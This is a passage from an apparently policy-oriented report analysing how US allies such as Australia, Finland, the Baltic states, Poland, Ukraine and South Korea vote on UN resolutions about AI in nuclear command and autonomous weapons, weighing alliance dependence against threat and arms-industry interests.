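No country under the American security umbrella followed the United States in withdrawing support for the resolution, which is strong evidence that allies do not simply defer to Washington. It is much weaker evidence about whether the need to operate with American forces shapes their positions, since the talks the resolution convened would not have changed what any soldier may do alongside an American one. Inertia would have produced the same result. The Netherlands and South Korea had launched the resolution the year before with American support and would have been embarrassed to drop it, and its other backers had no new reason of their own to withdraw.

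The allies may also have judged that Washington would not punish them for their votes. On 3 November 2025, three days before the vote, the American delegate explained to the committee why the United States had just abstained on Japan's nuclear disarmament resolution and voted against Australia's on the nuclear test ban. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate added in each case that the vote "in no way" reflected on the American commitment to the ally concerned. These assurances covered American votes on allied texts, not allied votes against American wishes, but they suggest that Washington did not regard UN votes as a measure of its alliances.

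### AI in nuclear command

The First Committee voted on Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications on 31 October 2025. (This date is from the official record; Klare gives 6 November, the day of the other two AI votes.) The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

The text made few procedural demands. Introducing it, the Mexican delegate said that it had no budgetary implications and set up no new mechanism, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), also an automatic transcript. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had already given up much of their original ambition in the search for agreement. The allies had just sponsored a text that did convene new talks, so the burden of extra meetings cannot have put them off this one.

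In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems that use AI until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own, and puts the subject on its 2026 agenda.

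Much of this repeats pledges the nuclear powers had already made, which Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision itself in November 2024. The Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026.

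The resolution's wording is broader than the pledges, however. The 2022 commitment applies human control to actions critical to a launch decision, while the resolution applies it to command systems as a whole, which RSIS describes as including situational awareness, planning and force management. A military planner might fear that this demand would extend to software for sorting sensor data or routing messages. The three Western nuclear powers gave a different public reason, that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI in nuclear command.

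In the United Nations committee vote, all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. Together they accounted for 31 of the 44 abstentions. The abstainers included Belgium and Norway, which have pressed hardest of the nine for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Australia was the only one of the nine to vote in favour.

The European Union split by NATO membership. Of its 27 members, the 22 that belong to NATO and have no nuclear weapons abstained, and France voted against. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which are outside NATO, voted in favour, and Austria and Malta were among the main sponsors. EU members share foreign policy institutions and usually try to vote together on disarmament, so the split is hard to explain by regional outlook. It does not prove that NATO membership determined the votes, because states with strong views against nuclear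 weapons are also less likely to join a nuclear alliance.

The allies that abstained were all under the US nuclear umbrella. A defence treaty with the United States was not enough to produce an abstention. The Philippines and Thailand have such treaties, but both belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone and have joined the nuclear ban treaty, and both voted in favour, as did New Zealand.

Hosting American nuclear bombs does not explain the vote either. Analysts generally believe that Belgium, the Netherlands and Türkiye host them, while Canada and Norway have none, and all five abstained.

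The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, where the nine countries were less uniform.

| Country | Paragraph on the technical failings of AI | Paragraph putting the subject on the 2026 agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| Canada | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| Japan | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| Netherlands | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
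| Norway | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Poland | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| South Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| *Britain, France, United States* | Against | Against | Against |

Belgium, Canada and Japan wanted to keep discussing the subject even though the three nuclear powers in their alliances did not. South Korea, however, was the only non-nuclear ally to vote against the technical paragraph, a warning that malfunctions, intrusions, biases and hallucinations in AI systems could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. A year earlier, South Korea had hosted the summit whose Blueprint for Action called human control in nuclear decisions "especially crucial".

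Seoul gave no public explanation, and a vote on a single paragraph can be a mistake. When the Assembly voted on the same paragraph a month later, seven states voted against it instead of eight, according to Reaching Critical Will, whose totals do not name the states.

Among the allies that abstained, only Japan explained its vote to the committee. Its delegate praised Mexico's efforts and said that Japan had abstained because of the need to balance the risks of AI against its opportunities. This is close to the argument of the three nuclear powers. But Switzerland and Australia voted in favour despite similar reservations. Switzerland said that the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Australia wanted more about opportunities. A concern about balance therefore does not by itself explain Japan's abstention.

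Snyder's other fear, entrapment, should have made the allies more likely to vote yes. The resolution describes a nuclear launch that no leader intended, which is the clearest case of entrapment, and countries with American bases would be among the likely targets of any reply. Eight of the nine still abstained. They may have feared weakening the American nuclear guarantee more than they feared such a launch. They may also have thought the American pledges good enough, or preferred to raise the matter in private, as NATO members can in the alliance's nuclear planning meetings.

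### Is it only habit?

A sceptic could argue that the vote had little to do with AI. American allies abstain on or oppose many nuclear disarmament resolutions every year, and delegations often follow the previous year's instructions. Votes on long-standing resolutions do change little from year to year. For example, the resolution on assuring non-nuclear states that no one will use nuclear weapons against them passed the committee by 117 to 0 with 64 abstentions in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will, and by 120 to 0 with 62 abstentions in 2025.

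The objection is partly right. Resolution 80/23 was new, so no delegation had an earlier vote to repeat, but it came in a batch of nuclear texts that the same diplomats handle together. The allies' abstentions are therefore poor evidence of how they would vote on a rule about AI in tanks or drones. When the committee took up the autonomous weapons resolution six days later, 27 of the 29 NATO members that had abstained on nuclear command neither opposed it nor abstained.

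But allies do not abstain on every nuclear resolution. In the same two weeks, Norway and Brazil proposed a group of experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament. The United States voted against, citing the cost, but all nine countries voted for the paragraph creating the group. All nine also supported a meeting on help for the victims of nuclear weapons, while Britain and France opposed it and the United States abstained. Australia's resolution on the test ban treaty passed by 172 votes to 1, with only the United States voting against.

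Japan voted for a resolution on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, voted against the one on the ban treaty, and abstained on the one on AI in nuclear command.

The allies seem to judge nuclear texts by whether they affect the American deterrent. Texts on testing, verification and help for victims don't affect it. The ban treaty would abolish it, and 45 states voted against the Assembly resolution on that treaty. The resolution on AI in nuclear command falls in between, because it leaves the weapons in place but addresses how their owners should run them. Abstaining was a middle course between supporting and opposing it. If judging texts this way is a habit, dependence formed it, so the habit is little evidence that dependence is irrelevant.

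The votes do not show whether Washington asked its allies to vote as they did. There is no public sign of American lobbying on Mexico's text, and a government that relies on the American nuclear umbrella can see the problem without being asked. The votes also do not show whether an ally acted out of dependence or out of a sincere belief that the nuclear powers should settle such questions among themselves first, which was Russia's argument for voting no.

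A second vote under the 2026 agenda item would help with one of these doubts, because the allies would have had a year to propose the balance that Japan found missing. Meanwhile, states outside the umbrella have continued on their own. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reported that the 75 parties to the ban treaty ended a UN conference in December 2026 by calling for nuclear weapons to be kept under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend.

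Dependence explains much less about positions on autonomous weapons. Canada, Japan and South Korea each operate forces alongside American ones, and a treaty would affect those forces. But judging by their votes on future negotiations, Canada was less worried about a treaty than Japan and South Korea were.

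## Australia: fighting alongside the United States and relying on weapons reviews

In November 2025 Australia voted for every paragraph of the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, including the one on future negotiations. Six months later Powell, in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, listed Australia with Russia and the United States among the countries that oppose a new binding treaty. The two positions are compatible because the resolution left open what kind of instrument any negotiations would produce. Australia has argued since at least 2018 that armed forces can keep autonomous weapons lawful by applying existing law at every stage of a weapon's life.

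### Premature or unnecessary

In November 2018 Australia told the CCW's parties that a ban on autonomous weapons was "premature at this stage". In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, its Permanent Mission in Geneva argued that states had not agreed on a definition, did not understand the technology well, and disagreed about whether such weapons existed. It added that armed forces would have their own reasons to avoid systems nobody could control or predict, because those systems had no military use.

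The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, later gave a parliamentary inquiry three reasons for Canberra's reluctance: the lack of an agreed definition, the benefits of the technology, and the belief that existing weapons reviews were a good enough safeguard. Only the first concerns timing, and the expert group agreed on a definition in September 2026. The other two would count against a treaty just as much in ten years, so a government that still relies on them is arguing that new prohibitions are unnecessary.

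The Defence Department told the same inquiry that autonomous weapons could reduce casualties and the risk to its own personnel. It reviews new and materially modified weapons before acquiring and using them, and said it would not deploy a weapon that failed its review. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records both submissions, and the committee sided with Defence.

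### The System of Control

Australia set out the fuller argument in a 2019 working paper on its "System of Control", which divides a weapon's life into nine stages. Sanders (2024), a legal scholar who served for decades in the Australian Army, explains how the system works in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*. Suppose Australia wanted a drone that searches for mobile air defence radars and attacks them without its operator approving each attack.

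Control begins with the government, which uses white papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies to set out what the armed forces should acquire and broadly how they should use it. Ministers could decide then not to acquire such a drone. If they do want one, designers determine what it can recognise and what it does when an identification is uncertain. They might program it to attack only the sources of certain radar signals, and to break off if another object comes within range of the blast.

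Engineers then test the drone against real radars and decoys, in bad weather and among civilian transmitters, and record how often it makes mistakes. Lawyers use those results in the weapons review, before the drone enters service. They might approve it for open desert but not for towns, and everyone at the later stages then has to enforce that limit. Operators also have to learn what the drone cannot do.

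In a war, rules of engagement and targeting directives further narrow the weapon's use. A commander might authorise it for one valley and two hours, after intelligence officers have checked the valley for civilians. After the mission, the people responsible for the earlier stages receive an evaluation and may change the software or tighten the rules.

Nobody in this example approves the strike on a particular radar. Sanders accepts this, and holds that a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if the design choices and the limits on deployment were good enough. States that want a person to judge each attack favor a treaty that forbids such strikes.

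The hardest case is proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The Human Rights Commission said AI could arguably never comply, because it does not understand the value of human life. Sanders argues that the drone need not weigh harm against advantage, because programmers and commanders can keep it away from places where someone would have to. This works well for a radar in the desert but badly on a road where a bus may arrive an hour after the commander looked, so the disagreement is largely about how long a human judgement stays valid.

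Sanders also criticizes the system for mostly describing what a modern military already does when it buys and uses weapons, so a government could adopt it without changing anything. It does not set the standard each stage has to meet. Lawyers reviewing a rifle can ask how often it hits a target at a given distance, but no one has settled how often a drone may mistake a civilian transmitter for a radar. Responsibility is also spread so widely that each office may assume another has checked the law.

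### The current policy

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) addresses the last of these problems. Every AI capability has an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, who answers for its actions and outcomes. The post changes hands as the capability moves from purchase into service, and the department must document each transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must record and accept the risks and limitations and tell the successor about them. An officer who delegates a task remains accountable for it.

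The policy is much less definite about standards. It requires "robust" testing but sets no pass mark. Staff working on a weapon must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when it needs an Article 36 review. The Accountable Officer also chooses the "control model", which may mean a person approving each action, a person supervising, or machines working with other machines. The policy rules out no type of weapon and sets no minimum level of human control over an attack.

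The policy turns diplomatic promises into instructions for Australia's own forces. The department presents it as carrying out the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 and the American Political Declaration. By the time the policy appeared in March 2026, the United States had dropped the declaration, but Australia was still implementing it.

### What Australia is building with its allies

AUKUS, the 2021 security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers other advanced technology, including AI and hypersonic weapons. At a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries flew their drones as a single swarm, exchanged AI models and retrained some of the models while the drones were in flight.

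Such exchanges are hard to fit into a system built on weapons reviews. A review covers the weapon as engineers tested it. If a partner can send an Australian drone a new recognition model during an operation, Australian lawyers have to review either every model or the process that produces them.

The two best-known Australian projects come from American companies. Boeing Defence Australia makes the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that fights alongside crewed ones, and Anduril makes the Ghost Shark, a very large uncrewed submarine, according to *Aligning for advantage* (2025) from the Canberra think tank ASPI. According to Powell, Australia will invest more than A$2 billion in the Ghost Bat and A$1.7 billion in the Ghost Shark, and both can carry out strikes. In a trial in late 2025, a Ghost Bat used a missile to shoot down a fighter-sized target drone. The government announced the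 Ghost Shark fleet in September 2025, and Fatimah (2025), in *Australia to spend $1.1 billion on 'Ghost Shark' drone subs*, reported that the submarines can operate from the shore or from surface warships.

Spending on software is harder to trace. Turillazzi notes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* that Australia pays for military AI largely through the same programmes as its networks, data systems and command systems. Most of that software would fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons.

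### Which treaty clauses would affect them

A two-tier treaty would affect the Ghost Bat and the Ghost Shark only if Australia let them attack without a person approving each target. Even then, the first tier would probably not apply, because neither is indiscriminate by nature and they would mostly be sent against warships and combat aircraft, which are military objects. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would not cover the two vehicles either.

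The second tier could affect both, but the Ghost Shark more. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged submarine is out of contact for much of its mission. If Australia allowed the Ghost Shark to attack while out of contact, limits on how long and where it could operate would directly restrict its use, and a rule that people must be able to switch it off in time might be impossible to obey.

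A Ghost Bat flying near a crewed aircraft is easier to supervise, at least until an enemy jams the link. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales, told Powell that anyone with a reliable link might as well use a remotely piloted system. Autonomy is therefore most useful to commanders when human control is hardest to maintain. That gives any armed force that expects jamming a reason to resist the control clause, whether or not it is allied with the United States.

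Cheaper weapons could raise more difficulties. The investment plan described in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* also includes small, expendable drones for use in large groups at sea, on land and in the air. ASPI wants Defence to buy more of these and rely less on a few complex platforms. One person could hardly judge every attack by a large group of drones. On land, some of the targets would be soldiers, and the Red Cross wants to bar autonomous weapons from attacking them.

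The text that the expert group adopted in September 2026 would restrict these programmes much less than earlier drafts. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the January draft included language on preventing a system from "significantly" changing its mission parameters without human intervention. Such a limit would matter a great deal for a submarine out of contact. Norway told the other parties on 8 September that the final report omitted a requirement for people to authorise such changes. Ireland regretted the loss of a provision on legal reviews after modification, according to the United Nations transcript, and the United States said that the group had needed more time to decide when and how to review modified systems.

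Defence already reviews materially modified weapons, so that clause would have required little change from Australia while requiring other countries to conduct the same reviews. Australia was not among the 26 parties that commented on the report that day. It may have been content, or it may only have seen nothing to gain by speaking. New Zealand, its neighbour and treaty partner, did comment, and asked for negotiations on a binding treaty.

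Australia did not block the expert group's new two-year mandate at the Review Conference in November. Russia and the United States did not block it either, so this is weak evidence of whether Australia wants the instrument to be binding. Powell's report from May is clearer evidence, and it suggests that Australia still opposes a binding instrument.

### Where Australia parted from Washington

The alliance probably shapes Australian policy. Australia wrote its 2022 and 2023 papers on autonomous weapons with the United States, and it is buying its most advanced uncrewed systems from American firms. The Strategist's *Should Australia be LAWSless* observed that Australia's opposition to a ban mirrored the American and British positions. But the AUKUS pact cannot be the origin of that opposition, because Australia called a ban premature three years before the pact was formed.

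Australia has acted without the United States on several other questions. It endorsed the A Coruña text in 2026. At the UN consultations in New York in May 2025, it spoke for 21 states, not including the United States, in support of the CCW's expert group (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025). Those states included Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea, all fellow signatories of the 2023 draft articles. They could evidently still work together without the United States, although it could easily have accepted their message that the expert group was making progress.

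Australia's vote for resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, is the strongest evidence that its positions don't simply follow from dependence on the United States. According to the official record, both of its AUKUS partners voted against the resolution, and the rest of the nine countries abstained.

Australia expressed much the same reservation about the text as Japan, which abstained, so that reservation cannot explain why they voted differently. Geography and law may have influenced Australia's vote, since it belongs to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone and none of the allies that abstained belongs to one.

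Australia also had more at stake than most of the countries that abstained. The Pine Gap base, which it runs jointly with the United States, relays data from American early-warning satellites, so the resolution's demand for human oversight of nuclear command systems could extend to equipment on Australian soil. This could have given the government a reason to abstain if it worried mainly about offending Washington, or to vote yes if it feared a false alarm, since Pine Gap would be an obvious target in a nuclear war. No public statement shows that either consideration decided the vote.

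Australia appears to share Washington's view of weapons law but not its hostility to international talks on military AI. The weapons Australia is buying give it its own reason to hold that legal view. Its officials may also simply believe it, since they have made the same argument since before the Ghost Shark existed. The votes don't show whether interest or conviction explains Australia's position, but they make it unlikely that Canberra just follows American instructions.

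### Can anyone check a weapons review?

Critics doubt that Australia can rely so heavily on weapons reviews. The Human Rights Commission told Parliament that the Article 36 process lacks transparency and accountability. Governments review their own weapons and do not have to disclose the results, and no mechanism enforces the duty to review. More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but only a small minority are known to carry out reviews systematically. Several countries with advanced weapons industries, including the United States, Israel and India, have never joined the protocol, although American forces review weapons under their own rules.

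The parliamentary committee was "persuaded" that existing law was adequate, and added that the state would remain responsible where no individual could be blamed. Its report cites no completed review of an autonomous weapon, so the committee was trusting the review procedure without having seen it applied to the hardest cases.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons* argues more broadly that the government and companies such as DefendTex and Skyborne Technologies are adding autonomy to weapons without adequate guardrails. It was published before the 2026 policy, which adds some of the missing guardrails but probably would not resolve that complaint, because it leaves the level of control to an Accountable Officer.

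Australia has tried to improve other countries' weapons reviews by example. It gave the expert group a paper on its own review process in 2018, and it convened meetings of government experts on reviewing autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. The Geneva meeting was meant to improve practice by having states share their methods voluntarily. This approach reasonably addresses the complaint that few states know how to do reviews, but it doesn't address the secrecy of reviews, and governments that don't want to do them don't have to attend.

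Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because an enemy could learn from a published review which decoys fool the weapon. But a government could report that it had reviewed a weapon, and how, without publishing the findings. Australia already supports reporting of this kind elsewhere in the CCW. In a working paper for the parties' 2025 meeting, the Australian Government (2025) welcomed a record 59 transparency reports under the protocol on explosive remnants of war and urged the states that had not reported to do so.

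A binding rule on weapons reviews could also cover states outside Additional Protocol I. Acheson reports that the January 2026 draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, and that a few of the observers consulted wanted them to be mandatory. Australia must already review its weapons, so a binding rule would add little to its duties, but it would extend the review requirement to any CCW party that accepted it. If reviews are as good a safeguard as Australia maintains, it has more reason than most states to want a treaty to require them.

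## How a hostile neighbour shapes a position

Australia has no hostile army on its border, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all border Russia, and in 2025 they decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Their decisions support the main rival to the alliance explanation, which holds that governments expecting an attack keep every useful weapon available, whoever protects them. Only Poland is among the nine countries compared so far. All five are in NATO and rely on the American guarantee, so Ukraine, which has no defence treaty with the United States, offers a useful comparison.

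### The argument from threat

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have about six million people between them, and Russia has more than 140 million. An army that will always be outnumbered wants weapons that do not each need a soldier. A pilot can usually fly only one attack drone at a time, but if the drones can find and hit targets themselves, one pilot can launch a dozen. Mines appeal to a small army for a similar reason, since a minefield slows an advance even where few troops defend the ground.

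Radio jamming strengthens the case for autonomy in weapons. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by the video it sends back, and the signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops low or comes within range of a jammer. Software that keeps following the target lets the drone finish the attack. The expert group's definition probably doesn't cover the weapon if the pilot had already picked out a particular tank, because a person chose the target, but it does cover a drone that searches the area for any tank.

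Jamming is therefore a strong argument for drones that a treaty would barely restrict, but a less decisive one for drones that find and attack targets on their own, because armies can also get around jamming with fibre-optic cable. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact, though it limits range and can snag.

Front-line governments also doubt that their enemy would obey a treaty. Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons and never joined the landmine treaty, whose members may not use mines even against a country that does. A government next to Russia that accepted such rules would give up weapons that Russia would keep. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty when they came to think war was more likely. Russia's absence cannot explain their decision, because Russia was already outside the treaty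 when they joined between 2003 and 2012.

### Leaving two treaties

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to do so. On 18 March the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. According to the news site Baltic Sentinel, they said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased. They wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice to potentially use new weapons systems and solutions", as JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) reported. The same reasoning would apply just as easily to autonomous drones.

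Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. The three Baltic states gave the UN formal notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December. The demining charity MAG gave 10 January and 20 February 2026 as the dates for Finland and Poland.

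There is unusually good evidence that the threat from Russia motivated the withdrawals from the landmine ban treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all cited the increased military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Estonia (2025) told the treaty's members that it had reassessed its security needs in a "drastically deteriorated" environment, and Lithuania's defence minister spoke of deterrence in Xinhua's *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty* (2025). Leaving allows Finland to start planning the return of mines to its defences, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to manufacture new mines, according to Abramson (2026) in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, which suggests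 that the governments' statements are not just for show.

The five do not seem to have been following Washington's lead. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but when it announced in late 2024 that it would send mines to Ukraine, it called this a limited exception to its own restrictions. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth lifted those restrictions on 2 December 2025, more than three months after the last of the five had given notice of withdrawal.

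Critics answer that front-line states are leaving at the worst moment. Human Rights Watch (2025) said that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. In a war on home soil, many of those civilians would be the defender's own. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, argued that such treaties exist to limit how states fight, so leaving when war may be near shows "remarkably bad faith" (quoted in Mines Action Canada 2025). At their December 2025 meeting, some treaty members also denied that mines have any military value that could outweigh the harm.

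A member of the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, cannot withdraw while it is at war, so a government that thinks it may need mines has to leave in peacetime. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, but the other members replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had the same exit rule, front-line states would have good reason never to join.

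### Mines and drones

Al-Monitor (2026) listed withdrawals from the landmine ban treaty among the difficulties surrounding the March 2026 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The UN votes only partly support that connection.

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its second resolution on autonomous weapons with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch 2024). The abstaining states included Ukraine and six NATO members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye. All seven border Russia, Belarus, Ukraine or the Black Sea. The United States neither abstained nor voted against. These allies were thus more cautious about the resolution than their protector, as we would expect if threat shaped their positions more than deference did.

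The timing fits this explanation less well. In 2023, more than a year into Russia's full-scale invasion, Türkiye was the only one of the seven to abstain in the First Committee, according to the United Nations. In November 2025 Romania and the Baltic states voted yes. A month earlier, Poland (2025) had told the committee that Russian military drones had entered its airspace in September and that Russian forces had later intruded into Romanian and Estonian airspace. So these four front-line governments became more supportive of the resolution as the threat grew and as the United States, their protector, moved from accepting the resolution to opposing it.

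A change in the text explains this better. The 2025 resolution dropped the previous year's consultations outside the CCW, and front-line governments may have objected mainly to a new forum. They did not say so publicly. For the 2024 vote, Reaching Critical Will lists an explanation by the United States on behalf of a group of states and one by Türkiye, but no separate explanation from Poland, Ukraine or the Baltic states.

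| Country | Left the landmine treaty | Autonomous weapons, 2024 (Assembly) | Autonomous weapons, 2025 (committee) | 2025 paragraph on future negotiations | Joined the September 2025 statement of readiness to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Yes | Neither abstained nor opposed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estonia | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latvia | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | No |
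| Lithuania | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | No |
| Romania | No | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Türkiye | No | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Ukraine | No, announced a "suspension" | Abstained | Did not vote | Did not vote | No |

Whether a state has left the landmine treaty is a poor guide to how it votes on military AI. In the United Nations record for 2025, Finland and Estonia, which both left, voted for all eleven of the paragraphs put to separate votes. Latvia, which also left, and Romania, which stayed, abstained on the same three paragraphs, including the ones on a binding instrument and on future negotiations. Lithuania, the only country to have left both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, abstained on those three and one more.

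Poland was the most reluctant of the five. Its October statement described the CCW as a place to find principles that "reconcile defense development with the overarching obligation to protect human life". The statement is consistent with Poland's vote for the paragraph on future negotiations, but it does not explain why Poland abstained on the whole resolution when Latvia and Lithuania, which had more reservations about negotiating, voted yes.

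None of the eight countries in the table opposed the October 2026 resolution.

Front-line states differ more clearly in their Geneva proposals than in their votes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland co-sponsored the 2025 version of the "draft articles", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The 2023 version added no new prohibition, so backing this approach restricts a front-line army very little. Finland instead joined France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and others in a paper on the "human element" in autonomous weapons.

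Finland joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft had grown from 42 to 76 by September 2026, and that 70 of them were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members.

Finland is the hardest case for the argument that threatened states resist restrictions on weapons. It left the landmine treaty so that it could use mines again, and its border with Russia is longer than those of the other four departing states combined. It still supports talks on limiting autonomous weapons. One possible reason is that a landmine ban removes a weapon the army already knows how to use on that border, whereas a two-tier treaty would leave most autonomous weapons available under conditions.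 Finland may also think those conditions are right, since it supported them before it left the landmine treaty.

### What Ukraine has supported

Ukraine has more reason than any other country in this report to want autonomous drones. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Ukraine as a battlefield where forces are now deploying autonomous weapons, but does not identify which side. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) uses the broader phrase "AI-assisted weapons", which would include drones that follow a target a pilot has chosen. The two phrases are easy to confuse, and much of what Ukraine is known to use falls under the broader one.

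The Ukrainian government endorsed the A Coruña text in February 2026. The text does not ban any weapons, so it does not conflict with Ukraine's use of drones in the war. Poland and the three Baltic states, which are at peace, did not endorse it. A government already fighting with these weapons may find it easier to sign principles about their responsible use than one that has not yet decided what to buy. Ukraine may also have wanted to please the European governments that supply it.

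In November 2025 Ukraine also co-submitted a working paper with the European Union (2025) that supported human judgement and control over autonomous weapons and the two-tier approach. The paper goes further than A Coruña, but it is weak evidence of what Ukraine would accept, because Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and candidates often align with the Union's foreign policy statements. The EU also submitted the paper on behalf of Poland, a member state that abstained on the UN resolution in the same month.

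When Ukraine had to take a position of its own, it avoided committing itself. It abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. On 6 November 2025 its delegation voted on a resolution about security in the Mediterranean but did not vote on the autonomous weapons resolution later that day. It may have wanted to avoid both abstaining alongside China and Iran and voting for a text that restricted its options, or its delegate may have been out of the room. It also did not join the 42 states that were ready to negotiate. A year later it did not block the expert group's new mandate, though Russia did not block it either.

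Ukraine has supported human control as a principle in non-binding texts. Its past votes and signatures do not amount to support for a treaty, but it has not publicly opposed one either.

### Can threat be separated from dependence?

A country with a stronger and hostile neighbour usually needs a strong ally, so threat and dependence tend to rise together. When a government begins to doubt that its ally will come, it would try harder to please Washington if it is moved mainly by dependence, but stock up on weapons it can use alone if it is moved mainly by threat. The withdrawals from the landmine ban treaty look much more like preparation to fight alone, or at least to hold out until help arrives, since mines are cheap and an army can lay them before reinforcements land.

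Finland comes closest to a natural experiment, because it bordered Russia for decades without an alliance and joined NATO only in April 2023. It co-wrote the European two-tier proposal in July 2022, when it was still outside NATO and Russia had invaded Ukraine a few months earlier, and it still supports that approach as a member. Neither the invasion nor the American guarantee seems to have changed its position on autonomous weapons. Finland is only one case, though, and its government may already have had NATO membership in mind in 2022.

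Norway poses a different problem for the argument from threat. It also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the landmine treaty and asked in 2026 for a strong mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Norway may feel safer than Estonia because its border is short, remote and easier to defend. But if the only sign that a government feels safe is that it accepts restrictions, no evidence could disprove the argument, and it explains nothing. The argument needs a measure of threat that is independent of the votes, such as the length of the border or the number of troops across it. By border length, Finland should be the most reluctant of all to accept restrictions.

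The threat from North Korea and the alliance with the United States are almost impossible to separate as influences on South Korea's position. South Korea abstained on the 2025 UN resolution supporting the landmine treaty, as did the United States, Ukraine and the five members leaving the treaty. Russia cast the only vote against. The United States stayed out of the treaty on the grounds that it needed mines to defend South Korea.

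Türkiye's positions are the reverse of Finland's. It voted for the landmine resolution in 2025, two days before abstaining again on autonomous weapons. A government that wanted every weapon available for its defence would be unlikely to give up mines while resisting limits on drones. Trade may explain the difference, since Türkiye is one of the world's largest exporters of armed drones and has no comparable trade in landmines to protect.

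## How an arms industry shapes a position: South Korea

Türkiye may resist limits on autonomous weapons to protect its drone sales, but many other arms exporters do not resist them. The three largest exporters split over the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. France, the second largest, voted for every paragraph, while the United States and Russia voted against the whole text. The size of a country's arms industry therefore predicts very little about its position, though the kind of weapon it makes may predict more. South Korea is a useful case because it exports a lot of arms, has explained its views on military AI at length, and has companies that built guns able to find their own targets almost twenty years ago.

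### How a company's interest could reach Geneva

A defence ministry may defend products that its companies have already sold. If a treaty outlawed one mode of a missile battery, the ministry would have to refit its own batteries and deal with foreign buyers who had paid for that mode. If this concern were shaping a country's position, its diplomats would object to the clause that affects the product and accept equally strict clauses that don't. The objection should also appear at about the time the product goes on sale, so a government that made the same argument ten years earlier had some other reason.

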